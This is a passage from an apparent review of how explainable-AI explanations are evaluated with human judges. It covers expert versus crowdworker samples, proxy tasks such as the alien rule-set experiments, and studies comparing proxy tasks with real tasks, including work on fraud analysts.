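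*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) gave both groups the same task, although again with local explanations. In the study, 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rated the truthfulness of eight news items before and after seeing an AI system's rating. The system was simulated, and its ratings were deliberately wrong for two of the items. One third of the participants saw only the rating, one third also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and one third saw the rating with a short written explanation. People wrote or marked up all of these explanations, so they show what a good system might produce, not what an existing one does.

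With the system's help, accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.82 among the crowdworkers, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 among the journalists. The written explanations helped the crowdworkers most and brought them close to the journalists' accuracy. The journalists, however, were less inclined to follow the system when it was wrong. If the study had tested only journalists, the results would have suggested that the explanations made no difference to accuracy. Results from crowdworkers alone would have exaggerated how readily professionals follow a mistaken system.

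*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with the help of local AI explanations. The explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even when it is wrong. Experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. These results suggest that lay judges will overstate how far an explanation sways a professional. It is unknown whether this also holds for global explanations, because they don't give judges a single recommendation to accept or reject.

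### What experts cost

People with the right knowledge are rare on crowdsourcing platforms, where researchers find most of their participants. Of the 316 people who judged credit explanations for *Explanation Navigator*, six (1.9%) said they had extensive knowledge of credit applications, and eleven (3.5%) said the same about AI. At the first rate, a researcher would have to question about 5,300 people to find 100 who claim to know credit applications well. Specialists in narrower subjects are even harder to find. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which concerns labels for single neurons, says the chance of recruiting a specialist in that field through crowdsourcing is practically zero.

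Expert samples are therefore small, and dividing them between conditions leaves even fewer experts in each. Schmitt and colleagues had eight, nine and ten journalists in their three conditions, compared with at least 132 crowdworkers in each. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested two global explanations and one based on attributions on ten experts and ten novices. It also compared two ways of presenting the explanations, which left five experts for each.

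The single data scientist who noticed the three labels for federal employees shows how little such numbers can establish. One in 11 is 9%. Let p be the share of all comparable data scientists who would notice the problem. The exact 95% interval contains the values of p that are reasonably compatible with the result. At its lower end, the chance that at least one person in 11 notices is only 2.5%:

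1 − (1 − p)¹¹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.002

At its upper end, the chance that no more than one person notices is only 2.5%:

(1 − p)¹¹ + 11p(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.41

So the true share of data scientists who would notice the problem could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 41%. If 10 people out of 110 had noticed it, the interval would run from 4% to 16%. Both intervals assume a random sample, but Kaur and colleagues recruited their 11 participants through one company's mailing list and had to meet them in person.

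Comparisons between explanations are even less reliable with so few participants. Suppose that eight of ten risk managers find the faulty rule in one version of an explanation and five of ten find it in another. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 35% of the time. Similarly, Schmitt and colleagues found no significant difference between journalists and crowdworkers when they had written explanations, but with ten journalists, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

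A researcher can collect more data from each expert by having everyone judge both versions, or by asking about many rules. If eleven experts each assess forty rules, they provide 440 judgements. The researcher can learn a good deal from these about the rules and those eleven people, but much less about other experts, because one person's forty judgements all reflect the same training and habits.

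Experts' beliefs can also distort how they judge an explanation. A doctor who considers asthma a serious risk, as the doctors in the pneumonia project did, might reject the asthma rule as a bad explanation, even though it described exactly what the model had learned. The problem was using the model for admissions. A questionnaire therefore has to ask separately whether the expert understands the rule and whether they would let a hospital act on it.

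People's beliefs can also lead them to accept an explanation. One participant in Kaur and colleagues' survey thought scrambled charts made sense, reasoning that college education, full-time work and marriage go with a high income. People who know a subject well have more knowledge to draw on for this kind of reasoning.

### When experts are the wrong judges

None of this makes experts the better choice in general. If a bank publishes its rules so that applicants can see how to improve their chances, a risk manager's approval does not show that applicants can understand them. The risk manager knows what "credit utilisation" means and can't easily read the rules the way someone who doesn't would.

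In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue that the field has mostly served technical users and neglected everyone else. They selected twelve forms of explanation that require no technical knowledge, including decision trees, rules and charts of a feature's effect, and discussed mock-ups of them with 32 lay people. Lay people also want explanations for different purposes. In one of the paper's examples, a homeowner wants to know how to raise a model's valuation of a house, while an estate agent wants to know why the model's estimate differs from the agent's own.

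Experts and beginners may also want different kinds of explanation. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, people who know a domain well can often decide a case from the raw data, so they depend less on local explanations and care more about how the model works overall. If so, experts' enthusiasm for a global explanation is weak evidence that beginners would want one.

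Lay people may also notice things that professionals miss. Suresh and colleagues point out that people who live with a system's errors are often better placed to recognise them than its developers, who usually suffer no consequences. But lay people's knowledge is also limited to their own experience, so a crowdworker who has never applied for a loan can't stand in for a refused applicant any more than a risk manager can.

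### Choosing and screening judges

The choice of judges has to start from the question they will be asked, including who will act on the answer. Even highly qualified judges will seem unimpressed if the question doesn't suit the explanation. State and colleagues asked legal experts how well they understood a credit decision, and some found a global ranking of features completely unhelpful. This is unsurprising, because the question was about a single decision. The same lawyers might have found the ranking useful if they had been asked whether the model relies on a feature that the law forbids.

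For the bank, the choice might look like this:

| Question | Suitable judges | How to screen them |
|---|---|---|
| Should the bank use this model to approve loans? | Risk managers who know how the bank will use the scores, together with a data scientist | Ask them to find a planted fault in a practice rule set |
| Has an error in the data affected the rules? | Data scientists who know how the bank records its data | Ask them what each number in a sample explanation measures |
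| Can applicants work out how to improve their chances? | People who have recently applied for a loan or soon will | Ask about their borrowing and exclude those who work in finance |
| Can people see which features rank highest? | Almost anyone, including crowdworkers | Check that they have read the instructions |

The top row needs more than one person because few people know lending, the model and the bank's plans equally well. In the pneumonia project, the rule became a reason to act only after researchers and doctors had discussed it. Questioning each judge alone would miss what such a group can find, but it would produce several verdicts instead of one.

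Job titles and self-ratings are weak ways to screen participants. Kaur and colleagues surveyed only people who rated their own experience of machine learning at 3 or more out of 7, and almost half of the respondents did not understand the global chart. A short test of the relevant skill is more informative. It should use different material from the study so that it doesn't teach participants the answers.

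Screening can also be too strict. Schmitt and colleagues excluded 167 of 600 participants for failing their screening questions, which is reasonable if the failures came from carelessness. But if a researcher excludes applicants who can't read a decision tree and then reports that applicants understand the decision tree, the result is due to the screening. The test should require only knowledge and skills that the eventual users will also have. A study can require risk managers to pass a test on lending because a bank wouldn't employ them without that knowledge, but applicants don't need it to apply for a loan.

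Researchers should then publish what they learned about their judges. The survey of data-analysis studies recommends reporting expertise in the domain, in AI and in data analysis separately. Researchers should also report separately what the judges knew about the situation, because a reader told only that "twelve doctors" approved a set of rules can't tell whether anyone had told the doctors how the hospital meant to use them.

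## How is a real task reduced to a proxy task?

Even the right judges may not be able to do the real task within a study. Risk managers might have to study several hundred rules for weeks to decide whether the bank should use its model for every future loan. Nobody would know whether they had decided well until borrowers had repaid or defaulted, perhaps years later. A researcher comparing two versions of an explanation would need to do all this twice, with different risk managers each time. Most researchers therefore use a proxy task that takes minutes and has answers they can mark.

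### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by how much of the real situation they keep.

Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. It saves no effort, but it requires the fewest assumptions because it measures how well users do the task the explanation is meant to support. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), for example, fraud analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer using local explanations of a model that was already in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow experts to do only part of the task, which shortens the study and makes experts easier to recruit. They also recommend comparing the explanations with ones written by people, which for the bank could be a colleague's account of how the model works.

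In human-grounded evaluation, researchers give lay people a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say how an input would have to change to produce a different output. This avoids the cost of experts, gives researchers a much larger pool of participants, and lets them control conditions such as time pressure. Researchers who use this method assume that the simplified task will "maintain the essence of the target application" and that lay people struggle with the same things as the eventual users.

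Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy for clarity, such as the number of rules, instead of testing people, so it requires no recruitment or ethical approval. It relies on the assumption that studies with people have already shown that the proxy reflects how easily they can use an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once such studies exist, and possibly also when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

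Researchers often skip the human studies that the functional level depends on. Suh and colleagues examined 237 papers that used terms for testing with people in their titles or abstracts, and 109 of them had no human evaluation. Many of these treated a method as obviously clear because its explanations were concise or in plain language. A single proxy also may not suit every case. The human studies in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage and colleagues, 2018) showed trends towards different proxies on different datasets.

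Doshi-Velez and Kim want claims to match the level of evaluation. If crowdworkers can predict a model's output from its rules, the researcher can say that people can follow the rules, but not yet that a bank will make better decisions with them.

### What is the essence of the task?

One way to find the essence of a task is to ask why it needs an explanation. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system. Credit scoring is one of their examples, because it may be impossible to list in advance everything that could make a scoring system discriminate. If the bank had a complete list of possible faults, a computer could search for them and nobody would have to read the rules. Risk managers read them to find faults that nobody thought to look for and to judge whether those faults are serious enough to stop the model, so a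 good proxy should still require both.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also hypothesize that the kind of explanation a task needs depends on several factors, including whether the task concerns one decision or the whole model, how much time the user has, and how much the user knows. They propose testing this in simplified experiments. If they are right, a proxy for the bank's task should cover the whole model, allow plenty of time, and draw on knowledge of lending, none of which a typical online study does.

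### From a lending decision to an online test

To abstract the bank's decision into a short online test, a researcher replaces the users, the stakes, the inputs, the explanation and the question. Each replacement removes something from the real task, and the researcher can check whether that matters.

Replacing risk managers with crowdworkers removes their knowledge of lending, so nobody in the study will notice that the rules omit a well-known risk. As a check, the researcher can give the same test to a few risk managers. They may score higher on everything, which does no harm if both groups do better with the same version of the explanation. Let d be a group's average score with version A minus its average score with version B. The researcher wants to know whether d is the same for risk managers (r) and crowdworkers (c). The standard error of the difference between the two values is:

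SE = σ √(2/nᵣ + 2/n꜀)

σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, and n is the number of people in each group who see each version. With 10 risk managers and 100 crowdworkers per version, the standard error is 0.47σ. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval is about ±14 points, so this check can detect only a large disagreement. Recruiting more crowdworkers hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only to 0.45σ.

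The stakes are also lower in a proxy task. A risk manager who approves a bad model may have to answer for the losses, while a crowdworker risks a few dollars at most and so has much less reason to read the three-hundredth rule as carefully as the first. The proxy task also makes both kinds of mistake equally costly, although approving a faulty model may cost the bank far more than delaying a sound one. The researcher can restore some of this difference by deducting more from a bonus for a missed fault than for a false alarm. Running the test with small and large bonuses would show whether the same version of the explanation does better in both cases.

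Real loan applications have dozens of features and some missing entries, and few of the applicants default. Test cases are usually tidy, and often half of them are defaulters. If 10% of real applicants default, someone who calls every applicant safe is right 90% of the time at the bank but only 50% in a balanced test. People may also become more suspicious when they see many bad cases. The researcher can repeat part of the study with a sample of real applications that has the true default rate.

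A proxy task may cut the explanation from four hundred rules to ten, which removes most of the reading and any conflict between rules that are pages apart. If the researcher writes the ten rules by hand, they will also lack the oddities of rules produced by an algorithm. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, object to hand-made explanations for this reason. An actual method may sometimes produce unhelpful explanations, and a study has to include them if users will see them in practice. A better short version would use real rules from the model. Testing it at ten, twenty and forty rules would show whether the gap between two formats stays the same as the explanation grows.

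Finally, the researcher replaces "Should the bank use this model?" with "What will the model decide about this applicant?" The new question has a correct answer, so a computer can mark participants' responses. But participants can answer it perfectly by applying the model's rules, even if those rules are absurd or illegal, so the task no longer requires them to judge the rules. To test whether this matters, the researcher can plant a fault, such as a rule that counts against everyone from certain neighbourhoods, and see whether the people who predict the model's decisions best also report the fault.

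It is best to make these substitutions one at a time, because if all five are made at once, nobody can tell which one caused a change in the result. Even a study with real users can contain several. *How can I choose an explainer?* used real analysts and real payments, but it raised the share of fraudulent payments from 15% to 50%, scored the analysts on accuracy regardless of the payment's value, and removed the option of passing a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reversed all three changes, used the same three analysts, and reached different conclusions about the explanations.

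Amarasinghe and colleagues also used two checks that would work for a global explanation. They showed the analysts some explanations made of random features and others made of irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a payment's timestamp. If people do just as well with these, the content of the real explanations isn't helping them. The researchers then interviewed the analysts to confirm that they had treated the payments as they would a client's. The bank's researcher could show some participants rules from an unrelated model, and ask a few risk managers what the test left out of their work.

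### Recipes and medicines for aliens

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is the refereed account of the rule-set experiment mentioned earlier, a careful example of abstraction. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of complexity make a set of rules hard to use. They made the rules about aliens because people have opinions about food and medicine, and might have answered from those opinions instead of from the rules.

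In one story, a machine-learning system had learned what each alien liked to eat in different settings, and in the other, which drugs treated each alien's symptoms. The rules had the same logical structure in both stories. Every question concerned a different alien, to discourage participants from applying what they had learned from earlier questions. A dictionary on the screen listed which foods were grains, which drugs were antibiotics and so on, and the invented antibiotics all had names beginning with A to make them as easy to recognise as foods.

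The hand-written rule sets resembled those that an algorithm might learn. One line, for example, recommended dairy or vegetables if the conditions were either "rainy" and "grumpy" together or "calm" alone. Participants did three tasks with such rules:

- In simulation, they saw three observations about an alien and chose a food or drug that the rules would recommend.
- In verification, they also saw a recommendation and said whether it agreed with the rules.
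- In the counterfactual task, they said whether the answer would change if one observation were replaced with another.

The explanations were global, since each contained all the rules the system supposedly used for that alien. But every question was about a single case, so nobody had to judge a rule set as a whole.

The researchers varied three kinds of complexity in the rule sets. The first was length, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in the recommendation part of each line. The second was the number of new concepts, which was 1, 3 or 5. Each concept stood for a combination of conditions, as a bank might use "thin file" for an applicant with few accounts and a short credit history. Some rule sets defined each concept by name on a separate line, and others spelled out the combination wherever it applied. The third was repetition, with each relevant condition appearing between 2 and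 5 times in the rules.

The researchers ran six experiments, one for each kind of complexity in each story. They recruited 150 crowdworkers for each experiment, 900 in total, and paid each worker $3 for a session that took 19 minutes on average. They kept only people who had answered a full set of three practice questions correctly, then dropped six more who had spent over five minutes on one question. That left 367 participants, with 52 to 70 in each experiment.

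### What slowed people down

The researchers measured accuracy, the time taken to give a correct answer, and satisfaction, which they recorded as a difficulty rating from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). They used regression to estimate the average effect of each added line, term, concept or repetition. The table shows those estimates multiplied by the range tested.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, recipes | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra difficulty, recipes | Extra difficulty, medicines |
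|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 10 lines | 8 | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| From 2 to 5 terms per recommendation | 5 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| From 1 to 5 new concepts | 24 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −8 | −13 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| From 2 to 5 appearances of each condition | 3 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

New concepts had the largest effect, each adding about 6 seconds to response time, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 seconds for each added line. After correction for the number of tests, the effect of new concepts was significant in both stories. The effects of lines and terms were significant in only one, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. Difficulty ratings largely followed response times.

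The comparison between concepts and lines is not quite fair, because participants had to work through every new concept to reach the answer but could skip a line as soon as they saw that it didn't apply. The estimates are also weak evidence about longer explanations. At 1.1 seconds per line, four hundred rules would add about seven minutes to every question, but only if the time per line stayed the same far beyond the ten lines tested.

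People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled everything out than when they used named concepts, perhaps because they could find the answer in one line without looking up a definition in another. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, because named concepts make the rules shorter. The result may depend on the experiment's alien setting, in which every concept was new to participants. A risk manager already knows what "thin file" means and wouldn't need to look it up. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity makes a difference.

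None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, which participants were told to put before speed. In pilot studies with time limits, people guessed when time was running out, and accuracy fell sharply. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the two experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer on counterfactual questions were about a quarter (medicines) or a fifth (recipes) of the odds on simulation questions. Someone who got 95% of the simulation questions right would get roughly 80% of the counterfactual ones right. Counterfactual questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer in those experiments, and people rated them a full point harder. Changing the question therefore mattered more than lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten, which is a good reason to choose a proxy's question at least as carefully as its explanation.

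The results were similar in the recipe and medical stories. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one story, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive in one. The three kinds of complexity also ranked in the same order across tasks. Lage and colleagues conclude that future studies could save money by using only the simulation task. But similar results across proxy tasks don't show that any of them would match the results of the real task. The medical story was meant to feel riskier than the recipe story, but a wrong answer harmed nobody in either, and both used crowdworkers and the same rule structures.

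Another reason for caution comes from an earlier study by much of the same team, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which gave 600 crowdworkers the verification task with very similar alien stories. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the later experiment. Going from 2 to 10 lines added 26 to 30 seconds, and going from 1 to 5 new concepts added 18 to 34. Length mattered about as much as new concepts in 2018 but much less in 2019, while repeated terms had a smaller effect than either in both years. The reason for the difference between the studies is unclear. The later study mixed three tasks and used only one rule set for each combination of settings, so a quirk in a single ten-line set could have shifted the estimate for length.

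### What the aliens leave out

Removing prior knowledge from a task limits the effect of people's expectations. Herman proposes representing that effect with a number between 0 and 1 for how far someone trusts their own judgement over the explanation. The number should be close to 0 for the diet of an unknown alien, so a slow answer is evidence that the rules are hard to follow, not that the reader disagrees with them. People are easily convinced even with such controls. *HIVE* (2021) tested local explanations of image models with tasks designed to limit prior knowledge and confirmation bias, and participants still found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

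But an expert's expectations also allow them to find a bad rule. If the asthma rule had been about aliens with an invented disease, participants would have had no reason to doubt it and could have applied it quickly and correctly. The alien tasks therefore measure whether people can follow an explanation, which is only one part of persuasiveness. They can't show whether people would accept the explanation or make better decisions with it. Narayanan and colleagues deliberately excluded explanations meant to persuade. They also distinguish intrinsic tasks, which require only the explanation, from extrinsic tasks, which also require facts about the world, and they say researchers ultimately care about the extrinsic ones.

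The alien tasks also remove the reason for having an explanation. Everything participants need is on the screen and every question has a known answer, so there are no unforeseen faults to discover.

Removing prior knowledge from a task could even change which explanation works best. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* describes a game in which players choose plants to feed a group of aliens, and local explanations show them which choice would have worked better. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), players of this game learned more from explanations that showed the smallest possible change than from those restricted to plausible changes. Plausible changes may be more useful to people who know what is plausible, but the players had no prior knowledge of what the aliens eat. Kuhl and colleagues call the scope for generalising from their study to other tasks, subjects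 and groups of people "extremely limited".

Using lay people can also bias the sample, because those who struggle with the tasks may be excluded. Lage and colleagues excluded 59% of their recruits and think that many failed because the tasks were designed with experts in mind. In their technical report, they instead describe many of the excluded people as rushing through to get paid. Unless carelessness explains most of the failures, the results apply only to people comfortable with formal logic, and the general public would find the rules harder than the reported times suggest.

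The bank could use an alien test to choose cheaply between two layouts of the same rules before asking risk managers to read either. The test would not show whether its risk managers would catch a dangerous rule. A researcher could get closer to that by first teaching all participants the same facts about the aliens, such as which drugs are poisonous to them, and then planting a rule that contradicts one of those facts. Participants would then have some knowledge for judging the rules, and the researcher would know exactly what that knowledge was. But they could find only the faults that the lesson had prepared them for, whereas a risk manager may recognise a problem from a loan that went wrong ten years ago.

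## Do results on proxy tasks predict results on the real task?

The alien experiments showed that several proxy tasks can agree with one another. To find out whether a proxy agrees with the real task, a researcher has to run both and see whether they favour the same explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this with local explanations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, and found opposite preferences on the two tasks for which kind of explanation people liked better.

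### How much fat is on the plate?

Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. For each meal, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients, and it was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Half of the meals came with an inductive explanation, which showed four other meals that the AI classed as similar and left participants to work out what they had in common. The other half came with a deductive explanation, which listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, such as avocado or bacon.

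In the proxy experiment, 183 crowdworkers saw each meal's true fat content along with the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second experiment, 102 crowdworkers judged the fat content themselves, which Buçinca and colleagues call the actual task. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw the recommendations alone, and 18 had no help.

| | Proxy, inductive | Proxy, deductive | Actual task, inductive | Actual task, deductive |
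|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy where the AI had made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People doing the proxy task trusted and preferred the inductive explanations, but those doing the actual task favored the deductive ones on both measures. Accuracy on the proxy task was the same with both kinds, at 64% overall. On the actual task, accuracy was also similar when the AI was right (78% with inductive explanations and 81% with deductive ones). When the AI was wrong, however, people were 15 percentage points less accurate with the deductive explanations, even though they trusted these more, and did no better than if they had guessed.

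Participants in the proxy task preferred the inductive explanations, which were also safer, while people doing the actual task preferred the riskier kind. A designer who went by preference would therefore have picked the safer explanations only by asking the proxy participants. This seems to be luck and doesn't support using proxies, because accuracy on the proxy task didn't reveal the difference between the two kinds.

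Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people pay less attention to explanations in the actual task. Predicting an AI's decision requires studying the explanation, but someone judging a meal can just glance at the recommendation. The proxy participants found the deductive explanations more mentally demanding, and people doing the actual task may have avoided that effort by simply following the AI. In a small follow-up, eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the actual task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the inductive kind, as in the proxy experiment. This result makes the account plausible but doesn't prove it, because these participants also differed from crowdworkers in other ways.

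The two experiments differed in more than attention. The proxy participants already knew the right answer, and the explanations in the actual task had slightly different wording because they had to support a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. But they compared only two kinds of explanation, on one topic, and the actual task was rather artificial, since participants didn't have to eat the meals.

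### Predicting a model and outwitting it

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested both global and local explanations. They measured the same people's understanding with two proxies, which gave conflicting results, but they did not compare either proxy with a real task.

The models in this study classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right about 60% of the time at this task, so participants had few useful opinions of their own to rely on. The main model was BERT, a neural network for text, which was right 89.8% of the time. For each review, participants first guessed BERT's prediction. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower BERT's confidence in its prediction or, better, reverse the prediction. They could change the wording, for example by replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but not what the review conveyed about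 the stay. BERT's prediction and confidence updated on the screen as they typed.

The study had 173 crowdworkers, about 25 in each of seven groups. Each person worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews in a 90-minute session, and explanations appeared only during practice. Two groups saw local explanations that highlighted the words in a review that were important to BERT. One set came from LIME and the other from integrated gradients, a method that adds up how strongly the output responds to each word as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the actual text.

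To produce the global explanations, Arora and colleagues trained a linear surrogate on BERT's predictions for about 13,700 further reviews. The surrogate gives every word a fixed weight, and its predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of those reviews. One group saw the words of each practice review highlighted according to these weights. Another group saw the same highlights plus a list of the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

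| Explanation during practice | Scope | Verdicts guessed correctly | Verdicts flipped in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | Local | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | Local | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Surrogate's weights | Global | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Surrogate's weights and word lists | Global | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

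No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. But people who had practised with the word lists flipped two and a half times as many verdicts as those who had seen no explanation, even though the lists were no longer on the screen. The weights without the lists produced a smaller gain, which was not significant at the usual 5% level.

The arithmetic of a linear model shows how someone can be good at editing and bad at guessing. The surrogate's score for a review is:

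s = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ measures how prominent word j is in the review, wⱼ is the word's weight, and b is a constant. If s is above zero, the verdict is "fake". To guess the verdict, a person must work out the sign of the whole sum, which depends on every word. But deleting word j changes the score by −wⱼxⱼ whatever the other words are, so someone editing the review needs to know only a few weights.

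Suppose b is zero and a reader recognises three words from the "fake" list, which together add 1.2 to the score. The review's other words, whose weights the reader doesn't know, add −1.5. The reader guesses "fake", but the total is −0.3, so the verdict is "genuine". After seeing the verdict, the reader can insert another word from the "fake" list. If it adds 0.5, the score rises to 0.2 and the verdict changes to "fake". BERT isn't linear, so its response is less predictable, but participants could watch its confidence and try again. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, and about one edit in five used a word from the lists.

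*Rules or Weights?* (2026) treats predicting a model's output and changing a feature to get a different output as two separate tasks. Which one matters depends on the user. A refused loan applicant mostly needs to know what change would get the loan approved. A risk manager needs a wider view of the model, but would also find it useful to know how easily applicants could game it.

Arora and colleagues ran the same test with a simpler model, a logistic regression, and showed participants its actual weights instead of a surrogate's. In the test phase, people who had seen the weights reduced the model's confidence by about 3 points more than those who had not. Arora and colleagues describe this difference as significant at p < 0.05 in the text, but their results table marks it only as p < 0.1 and gives a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero. The evidence that global explanations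 help people manipulate a model therefore comes mainly from the BERT word lists.

People can also predict a model's outputs accurately but describe its reasoning wrongly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people learn to predict a simulated AI's classifications of line charts from local explanations, which highlighted part of each chart. Some predicted the classifications accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A risk manager who made the same mistake could forecast most of the model's decisions and still misinform the bank's board about the reasons for them.

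### Do people prefer global explanations?

Asking people for their opinion takes less work than either proxy. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, asked 42 people recruited online about four explanations of a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The two global explanations were word weights from a linear surrogate and rules from a surrogate decision tree. The third, LIME, was local, and the fourth, Anchors, produces a rule that covers a group of similar reviews.

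Participants were more satisfied with the global explanations than with the local ones, but not very satisfied with any. On a five-point scale, the word weights scored 3.04 and the tree 2.96, compared with 2.62 for Anchors and 2.55 for LIME. Of the 39 people who gave a valid answer about trust, 27 chose the word weights, nine the tree, two LIME and one Anchors.

Response times gave the opposite result. Participants also judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with and without an explanation as a hint, and Cesarini and colleagues took faster answers as a sign that the explanation was useful. Anchors ranked first on this measure, and explanations with a narrower scope generally did better than global ones. But speed is a doubtful measure of usefulness here, since most people can tell a positive review from a negative one without help, and the results don't include accuracy.

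We can learn little from the ratings about global explanations as descriptions of a whole model, because the survey presented each explanation as the reason for the model's verdict on a single review. Participants rated all four explanations for one review and chose the most trustworthy for another. Some explained their choice by saying the words were "really related to the movie", which is a judgement of plausibility. The word weights were very faithful, matching the model's verdicts about 99% of the time, but participants had no way to know that.

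Reviews may also be unsuitable for this comparison. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, the studies that favoured global explanations used tasks such as predicting reoffending, where it is hard to see how the data lead to the prediction. The studies that found no benefit used text that people could read and check. If that pattern is real, a proxy task built on reviews will underestimate the benefit of a global explanation meant for lending, because people can't tell from an application form whether the applicant will repay.

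*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, by Radensky, Downey and colleagues, is one of the few papers that re-examine a self-reported benefit in a second study. Their system recommended research papers to computer scientists. A local explanation gave two to four terms that had led to a particular recommendation, and the global explanation listed the 80 terms that counted most overall. In the first study, 30 researchers chose their own topics. Fifteen tried each type of explanation separately and fifteen had both together. Those with both were more confident that they could explain how the system should improve (p = 0.015 against global alone and 0.030 against local alone), but neither difference remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

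The second study, with 30 participants and preset topics, did not confirm the benefit. It does not clearly refute it either, because the question had changed slightly and participants may have cared less about topics they hadn't chosen. The study also included tasks with right answers, such as spotting irrelevant recommendations and predicting which of three papers the system would rank last. The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy on either. On one of the two topics, people with only the global explanation made the ranking prediction faster than people with both, but a follow-up with time limits did not show that any type of explanation was better.

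Ratings can also fail to show a real benefit. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that participants could act on improved their scores, but survey ratings did not differ significantly between those explanations, empty ones and none at all. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were entirely correct, which is a problem for anyone who uses ratings to judge whether an explanation is good. The written commentary that Truss and colleagues added raised ratings of understanding and trust by almost the same amount for local and global explanations, which gives slight support for applying findings on local explanations to global ones.

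### Fraud analysts doing their own job

The two studies of fraud analysts come much closer to real work, although they also tested local explanations, each limited to six features. In both studies, the same three professionals reviewed payments that were hard for an online retailer's model to classify. They first saw only the payment data, then also the model's risk score, and finally also an explanation of the score.

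| | *How can I choose an explainer?* | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15% |
| Accuracy with data only | 62% | 77% |
| Accuracy with data and score | 51% | 82% |
| Accuracy with data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% |
| Seconds per decision with data only | 60 | 79 |
| Seconds per decision with data and score | 45 | 51 |
| Seconds per decision with data, score and explanation | 43–50 | 58–67 |

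The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study (p = 0.08) but raised it by almost 6 in the second (p = 0.03). Neither study found a significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the score. In the first study, explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost with the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that gain as statistically significant, but *How can I choose an explainer?* reports that it was not.

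At the realistic fraud rate, simply approving every payment would give an accuracy of 85%. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have brought in. With the values they chose after consulting the analysts, the formula is:

loss = (3 × value of missed fraud + 0.8 × value of wrongly blocked payments) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

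The 4 is the payment plus future purchases worth three times as much. The 0.8 combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). If fraudulent and legitimate payments had the same average value, approving everything would lose about 13%.

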